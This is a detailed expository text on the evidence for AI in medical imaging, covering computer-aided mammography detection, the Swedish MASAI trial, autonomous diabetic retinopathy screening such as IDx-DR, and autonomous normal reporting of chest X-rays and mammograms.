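American radiologists were slow to adopt the software until Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for it in 2002. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used it on less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, and on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms by 2008. By 2015, Medicare was paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20, which came to over $400 million a year.

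In 2007, after most of this growth had begun, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues reported that radiologists in ordinary practice read mammograms less accurately with the software than without it. The review article *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* cites this result as one reason early enthusiasm faded.

Fenton and colleagues studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities began using ImageChecker during those years, so the researchers could compare their results with their own earlier results and with those of the 36 facilities that never used it.

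After the seven facilities began using the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so chance could explain the difference. Fenton and colleagues estimated that for each additional cancer found, radiologists recalled 157 more women and 15 more women had a biopsy.

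By contrast, a 2008 study by Gromet of 231,221 mammograms found that the software raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Gromet compared readings from different periods, so other changes over time could have affected the result. Fenton's study also had weaknesses, since it covered film mammograms and the early months of use, when radiologists were still learning how to handle the software's marks.

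Lehman and colleagues designed their study to answer those objections. They used 625,625 mammograms, all digital, which 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists had used detection software for 495,818 and read the other 129,807 without it.

| Measure | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
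| Of these, ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Ductal carcinoma in situ consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, and some cases would never become dangerous, so finding more of it is of doubtful benefit when the number of invasive cancers found does not rise. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, which counts against the idea that the radiologists just needed practice.

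More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. If they had followed the prescribed order, the software could not have caused the lower sensitivity, since its marks could only have added findings. Some may have searched less carefully because they knew the marks were coming, or assumed that unmarked areas were normal. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis and radiologists may have used the software more often for difficult cases.

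### Why good laboratory results did not carry over

Early laboratory studies tested whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms, and it often could. The estimate in Hologic's manual that radiologists could have found up to 23% of cancers earlier comes from similar retrospective studies. But a mark helps a patient only if the radiologist believes it, and in practice radiologists had to reject almost all the marks they saw.

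Even a test with real readers can be misleading, because cancer is much more common in a test set than in a screening clinic. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, for example, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, of which 31 came from women whose cancer had appeared after a negative screening result. With the software, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

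Suppose the same changes occurred among 1,000 women in a screening clinic, five of whom had cancer. On average, radiologists would find half a cancer more and recall about 70 more healthy women, or roughly 140 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found. This is close to the 157 that Fenton and colleagues estimated. The match is partly luck, since the test used unusually difficult cancers, but the calculation shows how an aid can look good in a laboratory and disappoint in a clinic even if it works equally well in both.

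Radiologists could avoid those recalls by ignoring more of the marks, but they would then lose some of the benefit. Lehman and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which the software raises sensitivity by 20%. Radiologists would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but they would have to pick out one useful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. After dismissing so many false marks, they may well miss the useful one.

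The evidence on how the marks affected radiologists is mixed. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which the marks made no difference overall. In another study, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if it had no calcium specks and the software had not marked it. The first result suggests that radiologists ignored the software, and the second suggests that they treated the absence of a mark as evidence that a lesion was normal. Different radiologists could have responded in these different ways, neither of which the manufacturers intended.

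### A better result in Britain

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) write in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* that European guidelines call for this practice. A second reader raised cancer detection by about 10% in a meta-analysis cited in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, the report of the British CADET II trial. Few American practices used double reading.

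CADET II therefore differed from the American studies by testing whether one radiologist with detection software could match two radiologists without it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the investigators randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with software, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Because most women's mammograms were read both ways, the investigators could compare the two methods on the same cancers.

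Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and single reading with software found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with single reading and software, a difference of about five recalls per 1,000 women.

The British results look much better than the American ones, but the two are compatible. The American researchers tested whether a radiologist with the software did better than one without it, while the British researchers tested whether a radiologist with the software did as well as two radiologists. In Britain, the software could be worthwhile even if it found no cancers that double reading would have missed, because it might save a second radiologist's time.

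The trial had no group in which one radiologist read without software, so it cannot show how much the software contributed. If a second reader increased detection by the usual 10%, one radiologist alone would have found about 181 of the 227 cancers, and the software would have added about 17. If one radiologist alone would have found 195, the software added only about 3. The British radiologists also recalled far fewer women than the American radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study, who recalled about 9%, so the two groups may have responded differently to the software's marks.

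These results apply to programs that are now old. SecondLook's designers trained it on scanned film and did not retrain it when they adapted it to digital images from Agfa's equipment.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested newer software in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. After 19 exclusions, the analysis included 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

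The AI program, Transpara version 1.7, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, much as ImageChecker had.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. At that rate, screening 1,000 women with AI would take 1,100 readings (900 women read once and 100 read twice), compared with 2,000 under double reading. This 45% reduction is close to the 44.2% that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports for the trial.

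The investigators published an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women before the full results. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the interim increase in cancers found, from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000, was not quite statistically significant. The increase was significant in the full trial.

| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
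| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that women benefit, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and a more sensitive programme may find more of those. The investigators therefore chose interval cancers as the main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If AI had found only additional harmless cancers, the number of interval cancers would probably not fall.

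In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), but the paper presents these counts only as a description.

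The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4% because screening found more cancers, which is about two thirds of the improvement.

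*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that most of the additional cancers found in the AI group were small, invasive, and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel considers a sign of real benefit. Together, the results are good evidence that Swedish radiologists could cut their reading by almost half without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that women will live longer.

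The trial also cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of directing second readings to the riskiest examinations. A Korean study, AI-STREAM, is closer to the old American question because only one radiologist reads each mammogram there. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The study was not randomised, but it suggests that newer programs need not fail as the older ones did.

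### Less human reading at the same level

A radiologist interpreted every mammogram in MASAI, and Transpara issued no reports on its own. On a scale based on who approves the result, Transpara belongs near the bottom, close to ImageChecker. But ImageChecker gave American radiologists extra work, while the use of Transpara removed the second reader from about nine examinations in ten. This reduction came from the screening programme's rule for assigning readers based on Transpara's score.

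A low level of autonomy therefore indicates little about risk or benefit. ImageChecker left every decision to the radiologist, but after its introduction biopsies increased and the number of cancers found hardly rose. With Transpara, the main risk comes from a step that most scales do not record. If it gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, so there is no second reader to catch a mistake.

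In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Under the MASAI rule, the other 12.9% would have had only one reader. Version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5%, which would cut that share to 6.5%. A software update, or a decision to send scores of 9 to two readers as well, can change how many cancers get a second reading without changing the level of autonomy.

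## Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It is the usual example of software that replaces the human reader altogether, whereas in the Swedish mammography trial a radiologist still read every image. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, it became the first AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image.

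In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, so that they bulge, bleed and leak. Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Joseph Smith, a patient who spoke to KFF Health News, used to take a bus to a specialist, have his pupils dilated and wait a week for the result. IDx-DR does this check in the family doctor's office and gives the result during the visit.

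### From photograph to referral

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes sees her family doctor for a routine appointment. Her sight seems fine, and she has never been diagnosed with retinopathy. A medical assistant uses a retinal camera to take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The assistant needs no background in eye care. In the company's main trial, the operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

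The assistant sends the four photographs to the company's server, where one algorithm checks their focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If they are not good enough, she finds out within seconds and tries again. In the trial, after three failed attempts, the assistant gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and then tried up to three more times.

Another algorithm then looks for disease. It has separate detectors for the typical signs of retinopathy, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits from leaking vessels. It combines their findings into one result for the patient. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* gives the wording of the two possible results:

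- "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional"
- "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months"

A negative result therefore doesn't mean that the woman's eyes are healthy, since she could have mild retinopathy, which needs only another check in a year. The software may also return no result. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, states that the clinic must then retest her immediately or refer her. If the photographs are unusable even with dilated pupils, an eye specialist should see her, because a cataract or advanced retinopathy may be the cause.

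No clinician looks at the photographs or confirms the result. The family doctor still decides whether the test suits the patient, explains the result to her and makes the referral. If the result is positive, an eye specialist examines her and decides whether to treat her.

### The trial behind the authorisation

IDx, which made the software, paid for the trial. Between January and July 2017, investigators enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. None had a diagnosis of retinopathy or symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. Partway through, the investigators began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to have enough cases of disease to measure sensitivity.

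After the AI examination, a professional photographer took better images with a different camera. These included three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and optical coherence tomography (OCT), a cross-sectional scan of the retina that reveals swelling. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs on the long-established Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) severity scale, and the majority decided the grade. Disease counted as "more than mild" if at least one eye had level 35 or above on this scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina. The readers did not see the software's results, and an outside contractor prevented the company from accessing the software until the data were final.

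This was a demanding test because the readers could see damage that did not appear in the software's four photographs. A nearly identical system had a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory study, where experts graded the same photographs that the system analysed. Sensitivity in the trial was about ten points lower.

| Measure | Patients | Adjusted result (95% confidence interval) | Target |
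|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 with disease | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 without it | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 82.5% |
| Usable result | 819 of 852 | 96.1% (94.6–97.3%), not adjusted | 80% |

The adjustment to specificity corrects for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients. Abràmoff and colleagues say the software exceeded its targets, but their formal statistical tests used lower thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the software finds more than three quarters of cases, but it does not establish that the true figure is above 85%. If the software had also been wrong about all 40 patients without a grade from the reading centre, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

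The software rarely missed severe disease. It flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new blood vessels grow, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged on the same scale. Those studies had different patients, so they cannot prove that the software is better than a specialist, but they suggest that ordinary eye examinations miss many cases too.

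Ten of the 33 patients without a usable result had more than mild retinopathy, so this group needs to be analyzed separately. The label sends such patients to a specialist if a retest fails, so all 33 can be counted as referrals. The whole process would then have caught 183 of 208 people with disease (88%) and cleared 556 of 644 without it (86%). Counting the 33 as referrals leaves sensitivity almost unchanged but adds 23 unnecessary referrals.

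### What a result means for the patient

In the trial, 73% of patients with a positive result had the disease, and 96% of those with a negative result did not. These percentages depend on how common the disease is. Among participants not recruited for high blood sugar, about 19% had more than mild retinopathy. The table applies the adjusted sensitivity and specificity to two groups of 1,000 patients. One group has a similar prevalence. The other is from a clinic where the disease is less common, perhaps because the clinic screens the same people every year and has already referred most of those who had it. The table assumes that every patient gets a usable result.

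| Outcome per 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with disease | 174 | 44 |
| Positive, without disease | 74 | 88 |
| Negative, with disease | 26 | 6 |
| Negative, without disease | 726 | 862 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 70% | 33% |
| Chance that a negative result is wrong | 3.5% | 0.7% |

If the 58-year-old woman gets a positive result, she probably has the disease if she was screened at the first clinic but probably doesn't if she was screened at the second. Either way, she needs to see a specialist, who will examine her before treating anything. The FDA saw no significant risk in an unnecessary referral, since people with diabetes are supposed to have a yearly eye examination anyway.

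A false negative is more serious, because it can delay treatment. The FDA offered reassurance that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening may catch a missed case, and that patients should still see an eye specialist every year. The yearly visit is a weak safeguard because so many patients skip it, which is the main reason to put the software in a family doctor's office.

Repeat screening is a better safeguard, but it works less well than it would if each test were independent. In a separate study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each with two cameras, and 23 of the 24 got the same result every time. A patient whose disease the software misses this year will therefore probably get another negative result next year if her eyes have not changed. If her retinopathy gets worse, the software is more likely to detect it. In the main trial, the software flagged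 everyone at level 43 or above on the ETDRS scale.

### Why this disease suited a standalone label

Screening for diabetic retinopathy only has to determine whether a patient should see a specialist. The photographs are standardised, and the company and the FDA had an agreed way to judge whether an answer was right, the ETDRS scale. A chest X-ray like the former smoker's can show many unrelated diseases, and no single scale covers them all.

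Autonomy was also easier to justify because errors in diabetic eye screening are usually less urgent. The software can safely refer the patient when it is unsure or the photographs are poor, and a missed case usually leaves time for another test, whereas a missed stroke does not. Viz.ai's stroke program had almost the same sensitivity in its own study (87.8%) as the eye screening software, but its label depends on a clinician reading every scan.

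The FDA also judged the whole process, including the camera operator. The regulation it created for this type of product, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires manufacturers to provide a training programme, test its effect on users, and measure how results vary between operators and cameras. The label must warn that the device provides "a screening diagnosis only" and that patients need follow-up care.

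The manufacturer's acceptance of liability removed another obstacle. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous AI as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. This definition names a liable party, which Festor and colleagues did not do when they assigned responsibility to "AI". It also makes the product easier to sell, because a family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph has good reason not to want liability for the interpretation.

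However, the FDA's regulation does not require the manufacturer to accept liability. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes the arrangement as contractual and exceptional. Another company could meet the regulation and leave liability with the clinic, so a doctor would have to check the contract as well as the label to see who is liable.

### Later systems

After the 2018 decision, competitors could use the ordinary 510(k) route. The FDA cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt on 3 August 2020 (Innolitics, 2020) and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS on 10 November 2022 (Innolitics, 2022). Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports three systems with FDA authorisation and several more with a CE mark, but cautions that authorisation does not ensure a system is ready for everyday use.

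EyeArt has been studied on the largest scale. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (Ipp, Liljenquist and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a reading centre. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) gives its sensitivity as 96% and its specificity as 88%, citing a 2022 paper by Lim and colleagues. *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (Eyes On Eyecare, 2025) describes a later meta-analysis of 17 studies and 162,695 examinations, which found a sensitivity of 95% but a specificity of only 81%. At a prevalence of 20%, that drop in specificity would raise unnecessary referrals from 96 to 152 per 1,000 patients. Specificity varied considerably between the studies, probably in part because they handled unusable photographs differently.

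In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer. Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx) has tested LumineticsGo, a successor to its earlier system, at eight primary care practices. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, LumineticsGo uses a cheaper handheld camera and only one photograph per eye, which covers less of the retina and has lower contrast. Clinics could buy and move such a camera more easily, but the company had to retest the software because the images gave it less information.

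The original product's result categories also vary by region. The European version grades retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate or severe, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. This version has a class IIa CE mark.

### Few patients get the test

American clinics have been able to bill for these examinations under CPT code 92229 since January 2021. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (2024), Shah, Sokol and colleagues searched for the code in the records of almost five million people with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. Only 3,440 had received the AI examination by the end of 2023, or about 0.09% of patients with diabetes, as Hutton reports. The rate hardly changed between 2021 (58 per 100,000) and 2023 (58.6 per 100,000).

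The sample was not nationally representative, and billing records miss examinations if nobody submitted the code. More than 80% of the patients who had the AI examination were in the South, so a few health systems may account for much of the use. Digital Diagnostics reports that over 1,000 clinics have its system, but this figure does not show how many patients they test.

Low payment and setup costs cannot fully explain why more clinics don't use autonomous screening, though low payment is a common explanation. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* gives Medicare's national payment in 2023 as $45.75, while Eyes On Eyecare gives $40.28, and clinics must also buy a camera and connect the software to their records. But clinics that send photographs to a physician for remote reading need a camera too and received only $29.14 per examination, yet use of remote reading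 nearly tripled between 2021 and 2023. Clinics may have been put off by the software's price or the work of fitting it into appointments, or they may not have known about it.

The situation may have changed since these data ended. AEYE Health has begun to expand a version of its product inside Epic, a widely used medical records system, where doctors can order the test and see the result. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* bases its account of this rollout on a company press release, which gives no patient count.

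### Whether more patients get care

Trials of these systems in use have mostly measured whether patients complete an examination or go to a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their clinic or to the usual advice to see an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, compared with 22% of the usual-care group, according to *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*.

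Much of this difference comes from doing the test on the spot. A camera in the clinic with a human reader elsewhere might have achieved nearly the same completion rate. The software adds an immediate result, and RAIDERS, a randomised trial in Rwanda, tested the effect of that more directly. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that investigators screened 827 people and found 275 who needed a referral. They told some of them immediately, based on the AI result, and the others later, after a person had graded the photographs. In the first group, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% in the second.

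The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), but the comparison is a good one because everyone had been photographed and needed a referral. It suggests that removing the human reader can help patients by removing the wait for results. Even so, almost half of those who got an immediate result did not attend their referral appointment, and they cannot be treated unless they do. A higher attendance rate also does not establish how many people keep their sight.

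### How far the autonomy goes

IDx-DR interprets retinal photographs without a human reader, which places it in the top class of both the AMA's billing scheme and Lyell and colleagues' classification. It is often called fully autonomous, but this is accurate only for that step. The FDA authorised it only for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. Once a specialist confirms retinopathy, the patient is permanently outside this group, so IDx-DR cannot be used to monitor the disease it detected.

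It also does not check for other diseases visible in the same photographs. In the main trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with deposits or pigment changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The label warns that the software does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease, so by its terms these are not errors. But an ophthalmologist examining the same eyes might have noticed these signs, and a patient who hears "negative" may wrongly conclude that she can skip that examination.

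These limits rule out Level 5 on the driving scale. The closest match is Level 4, where a system needs no human backup within limited operating conditions. That match depends on treating a referral after failed photographs as the equivalent of a car parking itself safely, but one could equally describe the referral as the specialist taking over.

Clinics can also use less autonomy than the label permits. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes one institution that screened 1,052 primary care patients with IDx-DR and included a second, human reading of images, although the FDA had authorised the software to interpret them alone.

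## AI that reports normal scans without a radiologist

IDx-DR determines whether a patient needs to see a specialist without anyone reading her photographs. Two European products, one for chest X-rays and one for mammograms, issue only normal results. They report the scans they classify as normal with the highest confidence and leave the rest to radiologists, a practice called autonomous normal reporting.

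The software releases a scan only if its abnormality score is below a very low threshold. If the former smoker's X-ray scores below the threshold, the software writes a normal report and sends it to the family doctor, though no radiologist has seen the image. If the X-ray scores above the threshold, it goes to the ordinary worklist. Many of the scans on that worklist will also be normal because the threshold is so low.

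Oxipit, the Lithuanian company behind the chest X-ray product, explains in *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* that it automates reports only for X-rays that any radiologist would call normal. It sets this limit because radiologists often disagree about subtle findings and know the patient's history, which the software lacks.

### ChestLink

Oxipit received a Class IIb CE mark for ChestLink in March 2022. According to the intended use quoted in *Autonomous Radiology AI*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, ChestLink generates the report if it is confident that an X-ray has "no actionable radiological findings", and otherwise sends the X-ray to a radiologist. Hardian Health points out that all radiology AI analyses images without a radiologist's help, and that ChestLink was new in producing a final report that no human had reviewed. It prefers to call this partial autonomy,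 since Oxipit's "fully autonomous" doesn't account for the X-rays that ChestLink sends to radiologists.

A hospital is meant to adopt ChestLink in three stages. Oxipit first runs it on the hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could report. ChestLink then writes preliminary reports, which the hospital's radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff check. In the third stage, it releases reports on its own. Oxipit says in *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision before certification, with a sensitivity of 99% and "zero clinically relevant errors". Nobody outside the company could check this at the time, because European law doesn't require a manufacturer to publish the evidence it shows to the notified body.

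### How many abnormal X-rays get through

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports an external test on chest X-rays from 1,529 adults at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. AuntMinnie identifies the software as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists classified the X-rays as normal, unremarkable, critical or other remarkable. Only the first group counted as normal, so 429 X-rays were normal and 1,100 were abnormal, including 617 critical ones.

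ChestLink classified 130 of the 1,529 X-rays as normal with high confidence, but 10 of those 130 were abnormal. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was therefore 1,090/1,100, or 99.1%, and its specificity was 120/429, or 28.0%.

A family doctor who receives one of these reports needs to know how often they are wrong. Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink would have released, 10 were abnormal, or one in 13. The sensitivity figure doesn't show this rate because it compares the 10 errors with all the abnormal X-rays, most of which the software was never likely to release. The errors were mostly minor, though. Only one of the 10 X-rays was critical, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* says it showed a subtle sign of pneumonia.

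Plesner and colleagues also checked the radiologists' original reports on these patients, which had noted an abnormality in only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. This comparison makes the software look better than it is, because ChestLink held back 92% of all the X-rays, and a program that held back 92% at random would also have a sensitivity of about 92%. A radiologist may also leave an old scar out of her report because it is unrelated to the patient's cough. Comparing ChestLink with chance is more informative. About 94 of 130 X-rays picked at random would have been abnormal, compared with 10 of the 130 that ChestLink did not hold back.

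A looser threshold would release more X-rays, but the extra ones would be more likely to be abnormal. Each row of the table covers 1,529 X-rays. The first row is the Danish result. The second assumes a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 50%. The third applies ChestLink's Danish accuracy to a setting where far more X-rays are normal. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, found that 458 of 522 X-rays (88%) from general practices and outpatient clinics at an English hospital trust were normal.

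| Setting | Normal X-rays released | Abnormal X-rays released | Abnormal share of those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals, strict threshold (measured) | 120 | 10 | 7.7% |
| Danish hospitals, looser threshold (assumed) | 215 | 51 | 19% |
| Mostly healthy outpatients, strict threshold (calculated) | 375 | 2 | 0.5% |

At the strict threshold, ChestLink releases 12 normal X-rays for each abnormal one. Loosening the threshold adds 95 normal X-rays and 41 abnormal ones, or just over two normal for each abnormal. In a 2024 follow-up, Plesner's group tested several thresholds on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals (Medical Xpress, 2024). At a sensitivity of 95.4%, the software's critical misses exceeded 1%, though in many cases it still made fewer than radiologists did, according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing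 workloads*.

The mix of patients affects the results even more than the threshold does. In the third row, ChestLink reports a quarter of all the X-rays, and only about one in 200 of its normal reports is wrong. This may be too optimistic, because disease in outpatients could be milder and harder to see. But the share was also higher for outpatients in the Danish data, where ChestLink could have reported 11.6% of their X-rays, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, compared with about 8% for the whole group. The third row also fits a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% and missed no critical findings, according to a company release (Oxipit, 2022).

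All these figures depend on what counts as normal, and radiologists have no agreed definition. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), a group of British clinicians and researchers note that a normal X-ray for a healthy young person may differ from one for an older patient with chronic lung disease. They want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition before any hospital uses such software, and they want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used.

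### Vara's certificate for mammograms

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a Class IIb certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. Vara's software can report a mammogram it classifies as clearly normal without any radiologist reading it, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. In triage as the FDA defines it, a radiologist still reads everything. The certificate covers only organised screening programmes. Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that it does not cover a woman who has found a lump.

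Vara claims to have "the first breast AI certified anywhere" for this use. No earlier certificate for mammograms has come to light, but ChestLink was certified for the same kind of reporting four years earlier. Vara's Class IIb status does not show that it is autonomous, because a 2025 entry on Grand Challenge, a register of medical AI products, already listed it in that class when its stated use was to aid in assessing breast images.

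Vara attributes the certificate largely to a monitor called ATMON, which sets the threshold for each screening site. It also tracks changes in the mammography machines, the state of the system, daily performance, and the rates of recall and cancer detection. If any of these goes outside its set limits, ATMON switches the whole site back to having radiologists read every scan.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* provides independent evidence that software needs this kind of attention. It describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where the images or patients differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold.

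Vara compares its product to an aircraft's autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they should take back control. But a pilot takes over the flight that is in trouble, whereas an ATMON alarm protects only the women screened after it, unless somebody goes back and reads the mammograms the software has already released.

### What the German study tested

Vara presents PRAIM, a study of its software in Germany's national screening programme, as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. PRAIM tested a different mode from the certified one, because two radiologists read every mammogram, including those the AI had tagged as normal.

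Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged the mammograms it rated least suspicious as "normal". If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious mammograms to be clear, the software's safety net showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

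At least one of the two radiologists used the software for 260,739 women. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.7 when neither radiologist used it, and they recalled slightly fewer women in the software group. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some used it mainly for mammograms that already had the normal tag. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that corrected for this. Their checks support the correction, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. Vara also funded the study, according to MedTech Dive, and Stefan Bunk is the company's chief technology officer.

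The closest thing to evidence on the certified mode is a calculation in the same paper. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the results if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, which were 56.7% of the total. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, slightly less than the 17.6% increase they observed, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

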